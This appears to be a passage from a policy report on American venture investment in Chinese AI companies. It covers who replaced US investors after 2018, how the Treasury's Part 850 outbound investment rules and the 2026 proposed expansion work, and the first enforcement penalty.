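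If only the United States acts, investors from other countries can replace American ones. Luong told the commission that a US measure would be weaker without allies, since Chinese AI companies raised money from them too, and The China Project's *Chinese tech will lose more than money* (2023) likewise predicted that start-ups would look for it elsewhere. But other foreigners seldom invested without Americans. Rounds that had no US investor and were not all-Chinese made up only about 7 percent of transactions in CSET's data. Bauerle Danzman's *Statement for the Record before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) describes the United States as the main overseas investor in China, mostly through venture capital. Other countries' funds could expand, but Chinese investors were better placed to replace US investors.

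Some of these problems would shrink if the government banned investment only in named companies. Luong favoured such a list for military AI, because officials and investors would not have to decide which software was military. The Chinese company 4Paradigm, for example, won a contract in 2020 to supply decision-making software to the Chinese armed forces, but also sells to civilian customers. Without a list, one investor might judge the company off limits while a less careful rival invested in it.

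The weakness of lists is that companies are added late. Sequoia's China business first invested in Yitu, a computer vision company, more than five years before the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, and in DeepGlint, another image recognition company, about seven years before. An investment ban tied to the list would have come too late to prevent the early help that Weinstein and Luong worried about. It would still have stopped some deals, such as Walden's legal $35 million investment in the chip company SJSemi about a year after SJSemi was listed. The House committee recommended both a ban on investing in listed companies and limits on whole sectors.

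### Who funds Chinese AI companies now

Foreign investors have withdrawn from much of Chinese venture capital since 2018, which offers a rough test of whether Chinese companies needed them. *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (Wang, 2026) reports that, across all industries, rounds with foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of the value of Chinese venture deals in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023. Dollar-denominated funds raised nearly 14 percent of new Chinese venture money in 2021 and barely 1 percent by early 2025.

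The Chinese state took over much of the financing. State-owned investors supplied 82 percent of new limited-partner money in 2024. In January 2025 two ministries set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) national fund for early-stage AI companies, and a 100 billion yuan venture fund for AI and other priority technologies followed within a year. Government funds acted similarly during the earlier US-China trade war. Chen, Gong and Li (2022), in *Coming to the Rescue*, found that independent venture funds cut back in the industries most exposed to the dispute, while government funds kept investing and gave more follow-on money to technology-intensive start-ups in those industries.

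Wang concludes that the US investment rules may slow Chinese AI a little but are unlikely to change the outcome, because a lack of funding isn't what holds it back. However, the new Chinese money comes with harder terms. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals include a clause that makes the company buy back an investor's stake if it misses a target, and in about two thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Local officials also often require companies to reinvest in their area. A founder could therefore reasonably prefer an American investor even when Chinese money is plentiful.

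Domestic capital has also been less plentiful than the new funds suggest. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, by PitchBook's analysts Tng and George (2026), reports that venture investment in Chinese AI fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023 and recovered only to $10.5 billion in 2025. Rounds with foreign investors made up at most 10 percent of the total in 2021 and 3.7 percent in 2023. They therefore account for at most about $2 billion of the $15.5 billion fall between those years, and all-Chinese rounds account for the rest.

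China's own policies help explain that wider fall. Wang points to limits on the investment products that had supplied much private venture money, and to the government's 2021 campaign against large technology companies. The loss of American endorsements may also have discouraged some Chinese investors, but that effect can't be separated from the others in the totals. Foreign participation has since partly recovered, to 7.1 percent of value in 2025. In the first months of 2026 it reached 21.6 percent of value but only 2.9 percent of deals, so a few very large rounds probably account for the jump in value.

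Stock markets have become another source of money. Four Chinese AI and chip companies, including the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026 and raised $2.4 billion between them. The AI chip designer Biren raised the most, $792 million, even though it had been on the US Entity List since October 2023. Moore Threads, another chip designer added to the Entity List at the same time, had raised $720 million from investors in February 2025.

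Biren and Moore Threads had both received early money from firms in the House investigation, Biren from Walden and Moore Threads from GGV. Their later success shows that companies can replace American investors once they are established, but the early American backing may still have made a difference.

The separation of Sequoia's and GGV's China businesses, announced in 2023, is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The House committee expected less American expertise to reach Chinese companies as a result, but noted that US institutions could still invest in HongShan, formerly Sequoia's China business. Its start-ups may therefore have lost the Sequoia name while keeping some of the American money. HongShan also kept Neil Shen, who had led the business under Sequoia, and presumably much of what its staff had learned there since 2005. It closely resembles the American-trained Chinese investor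 Chorzempa had in mind. If such firms do as well as their former parents, American know-how may provide little leverage now, even if it mattered a great deal in the past. Intel Capital, another US investor, remained active in China after the splits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Capital's investments in Chinese AI startups draw US govt attention*.

A better test would compare start-ups founded after the Americans withdrew with similar companies that had US investors at the same age. It would have to include failures, since about 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed or deregistered in two years, according to Wang. It would also have to account for the growth of state funding and the worldwide enthusiasm for AI after ChatGPT. According to PitchBook, early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell by about two thirds between 2021 and 2025, more steeply than the market as a whole. That drop is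 consistent with Weinstein and Luong's argument, but also with an ordinary downturn in which investors avoided risky young companies.

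## How the US outbound investment rules work

The US government restricted American investment in Chinese AI before researchers had settled how much that investment helped. On August 9, 2023, six months after CSET released its study, President Biden signed Executive Order 14105. He declared a national emergency over China's progress in technologies that could strengthen its military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. He directed the Treasury to write rules for US investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.

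The U.S. Department of the Treasury asked for comments on an outline of the regulations in August 2023 and published a full draft in June 2024. It issued the final rule on October 28, 2024, and the regulations, known as Part 850, took effect on January 2, 2025.

In 2023 the Senate put a reporting requirement for outbound investments into its version of the annual defence bill, but the final law left it out, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Congress later passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, in another defence bill, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. Until then the programme had relied on emergency powers, and a president could have ended it by revoking the order. The COINS Act gave it a statutory basis and required the Treasury to cover more countries and sectors, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance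 Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* (2026).

The Treasury proposed the new regulations, Part 851, on October 22, 2026. It is taking comments until December 7, and the law requires a final rule by March 13, 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. Part 850 applies in the meantime.

### Who has to comply, and for which deals

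Part 850, published in full in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. An American company must also report notifiable deals by foreign firms it controls and take all reasonable steps to stop them making prohibited ones. An American executive at a foreign company may not direct a deal that would be prohibited for an American, but may recuse themselves and let colleagues decide.

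The rules cover purchases of shares, loans that convert into shares or carry similar rights, joint ventures, and new operations that an American company sets up in China. The target must be a Chinese company engaged in one of the listed activities, or a company that depends on such companies for more than half its revenue, profit or spending.

Part 850 also covers some of the pension and endowment money that is missed when investors are counted by where they are headquartered. Suppose a US university commits $10 million to a new fund run by the Chinese venture firm HongShan, knowing that the fund will probably invest in Chinese AI. If the fund then makes a deal that the rules cover, the university's commitment is covered too. The university can avoid this by getting a binding promise that the fund will not use the university's money for such deals. Commitments of $2 million or less are exempt.

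American investors decide for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or outside the rules, rather than applying for permission. Latham & Watkins' briefing *US Treasury Dept Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* noted that the 2024 draft contained no case-by-case review, and the final rule kept that approach. Investors report a notifiable deal within 30 days of completing it and may receive only an electronic receipt in response. The Treasury can exempt a deal in the national interest, but the investor has to request the exemption and justify it.

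The rules depend heavily on what investors know. Investors break them if they knew the relevant facts or could have learned them through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". The Treasury considers what they asked the company, what written assurances they sought, and whether they checked public information and commercial databases. It treats an evasive answer as a warning sign. This standard could be hard to meet for investments in China. Some investment firms told the House committee that they struggled to get basic information out of the country.

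Most exceptions are for investments that are unlikely to come with advice or contacts. Americans may buy publicly traded shares and index funds, for example, as long as they get no rights beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders. An investor who gets a board seat with the shares loses the exception. Other exceptions cover commitments that investors made before January 2, 2025, shares that employees receive as pay, and buyouts that end Chinese ownership of a company.

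### The tests for AI

Part 850 does not cover every Chinese AI company. A deal is notifiable or prohibited depending on what the company's AI is for and how much computing power went into training it:

| Test | Notifiable | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | The system's design is for such a use, but not exclusively | The system's design is exclusively for such a use, or the company intends it for one |
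| Other uses | The company intends the system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | No ban |
| Computation used in training | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences |

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The thresholds refer to the total number of operations used in training, not the speed of the computer. A thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach 10²³ operations in about 28 hours and 10²⁵ in about 116 days.

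The difference between designing a system for military use and intending it for military use is small, and an investor may have trouble telling which applies to a company. The compute test is more precise, but it mostly affects established developers. It would probably not restrict investment in a start-up that has not yet trained a large model, although Weinstein and Luong thought an American endorsement helped a company most when it was young.

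A notifiable deal becomes prohibited if the company is on one of several government lists, including the Entity List and the Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List. If a company meets none of the AI tests and does nothing else the rules cover, Americans can invest in it under these rules without notifying the government, even if it is on a list.

### What the 2026 proposal would change

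The Treasury has proposed replacing the AI tests with an outright ban on American investment in any Chinese company that develops a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The name comes from President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the system does not have to be unusually capable. Rhodium Group reads the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

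Part 850 defines an AI system broadly, to include any software or hardware that works partly through AI, but the tests for use and computing power leave many of those products outside the rules. Without these tests, investors would face the same problem CSET had when it compiled its list of AI companies. They would have to decide, for instance, whether a television manufacturer whose sets have voice control develops AI or only uses it.

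*US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the proposed rules would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. They would also cover Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) reports that Congress named supercomputing and hypersonic systems as new sectors, and that the Treasury used its power under the COINS Act to add biotechnology.

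The Treasury would also add the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list) to the lists that turn a notifiable deal into a prohibited one. A deal would be prohibited even if only an affiliate or subsidiary of the target was listed. The change would make little difference to AI developers, since the flat ban would cover them. It would matter more for makers of ordinary chips, since many investments in them would remain notifiable.

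Another change concerns companies that move their legal registration out of China. The American venture firm Benchmark invested in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore. The Treasury reviewed the investment but struggled to justify the review after the move, according to Rhodium Group.

Part 850 treats a company as Chinese if it is headquartered or legally registered in China, if its principal place of business (where managers direct the company) is there, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. A start-up could move its registration and managers to Singapore, bring in enough non-Chinese shareholders, and fall outside the rules while its engineers stayed in China. The Treasury proposes to treat a company as Chinese if it does most of its business in China, wherever its formal headquarters is. The proposal would also cover a company that any Chinese person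 or organisation can direct, by contract or otherwise, even without owning half of it. Part 850 has a similar test, but only for control by the Chinese government.

### Why the proposal is so broad

Rhodium Group says the proposal drops the compute thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify advanced models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more general aim, to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). The COINS Act lets the Treasury set technical limits for both prohibited and notifiable AI, so the department seems to have chosen the flat ban without Congress requiring it.

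Craig Singleton of the FDD told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can". That supports restricting some AI investments, but not necessarily all. The House committee's argument that harmless-looking start-ups may later win military customers is a better defence of banning them all. Under a ban, investors also would not have to find out how much computing power a company had used.

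Wiseman and Tang reported that Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, expected investors to need more substantial compliance programmes. The Chinese foreign ministry called on the United States to follow market principles and stop interfering in normal business.

Rhodium Group pointed out that foreign competitors could continue to make investments that American companies could not, such as European drug companies investing in Chinese biotechnology. American executives at foreign companies would also have to report notifiable deals they directed, which could make foreign companies see them as a liability. Rhodium expects Washington to respond by pressing its trading partners to adopt similar rules. The Treasury had acknowledged in 2024 that investors from other countries might replace Americans in prohibited deals, but found the effect too hard to quantify.

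### What the Treasury has learned so far

While writing Part 850, the Treasury estimated how many deals it would affect. In PitchBook's data for about 2021 to 2023, it found 180 US investors making around 318 investments in Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies, an average of 60 investors and 106 deals a year. The Treasury assumed that PitchBook had missed some deals, so in its 2024 draft it doubled the averages, to 120 investors and 212 deals a year. After commenters said this was still too low, it tripled them instead, to 180 investors and 318 deals a year, the same numbers as PitchBook's three-year totals.

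Investors have reported far fewer deals than that. The U.S. Department of the Treasury had received about 100 notifications in some 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is about 57 a year, roughly half of PitchBook's average and less than a fifth of the final estimate.

The shortfall does not show that investors ignored the rules. The Treasury treated all 318 deals as notifiable to find the highest likely cost, so its estimate includes prohibited deals, which should have stopped, and deals with companies that meet none of the tests. US investment in China had also shrunk since 2021, the first year in the PitchBook data. On the other hand, notifications can cover joint ventures and loans that the PitchBook figures leave out, and two Americans who join the same funding round must each report it. The number of notifications is therefore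 a poor measure of how many investors complied or how many deals the rules deterred.

### The first penalty

At least one investor failed to report an investment. On April 19, 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, the US parent company of the start-up supporter Plug and Play Tech Center, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The Treasury fined Amidi $200,000, the first penalty under the programme, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment Security* reports that the Treasury issued the penalty in July 2026 and announced it on October 7.

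According to a Taiwanese news report (方, 2026, *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰*), the Treasury found the deal through routine monitoring and did not accuse Noematrix of wrongdoing. The department did not explain how it calculated the fine, which was more than twice the size of the investment. The maximum civil penalty under Part 850 is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the deal.

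Before 2025, the fund could have bought the stake without Amidi telling the US government. Under Part 850, the purchase was still legal, but Amidi had to report it within 30 days, probably because Noematrix's AI controls robots. Under the proposal, Amidi would probably have to stop the fund from buying the stake, because Noematrix develops AI and the stake cost more than $50,000.

If the fund had paid $45,000, the proposed rules would not apply, even if Noematrix got the same advice and contacts from Plug and Play. This fits poorly with the idea that American investors matter for more than their money, but there is a practical case for exempting small deals. The Treasury's cost estimates for Part 850 work out at about $13,000 to $29,000 for each deal that an investor checks and reports. The higher figure is nearly a third of what the fund paid for its stake in Noematrix.

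A count by headquarters, like CSET's, might well have classed the fund in this case as a Chinese investor, but Part 850 made its American parent responsible.

### The rules and the study's recommendations

The executive order and the Treasury's explanation of the final rule both rely on the idea of intangible benefits. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease had made a related argument before Weinstein and Luong, so the shared idea does not show that Weinstein and Luong influenced the rules. The final rule's background section, cost analysis and regulatory text do not cite the CSET study, and the Treasury used PitchBook's data for its estimate.

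Biden's order was fairly consistent with the study's advice to set clear objectives. It concentrated on military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities, and left out the supply-chain worries that had complicated the earlier bills. The 2026 proposal is less focused. Its biotechnology ban would cover companies that use biological systems to make medicines or biofuels, and the security risk in many of those investments is harder to see.

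The notification requirement gives the government some of the data that Weinstein and Luong wanted it to collect. They had suggested a pilot programme, but the Treasury introduced reporting and bans together. The Treasury also keeps the notifications confidential, though it may publish anonymised data. The proposal would largely end this reporting for AI, because few legal deals would be left to report. The government would then know less about any investments below $50,000, which would be neither prohibited nor notifiable.

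Weinstein and Luong also suggested extending the Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List to private companies. Part 850 does not add any companies to that list, but it now bars Americans from buying even a private stake in a company on it if that company does anything the rules cover.

Part 850 follows the study most closely on the Entity List, although it does not ban every investment in a listed company. Walden's investment in SJSemi, which was already on the list, would have been illegal under these rules. Part 850 does not make Americans sell stakes they already held, an option Weinstein and Luong had raised. The Treasury can force a sale only if the deal was prohibited when the investor made it. The exception for publicly traded shares also applies to companies on the Entity List, so Part 850 does not stop Americans from buying Biren's shares in Hong Kong.
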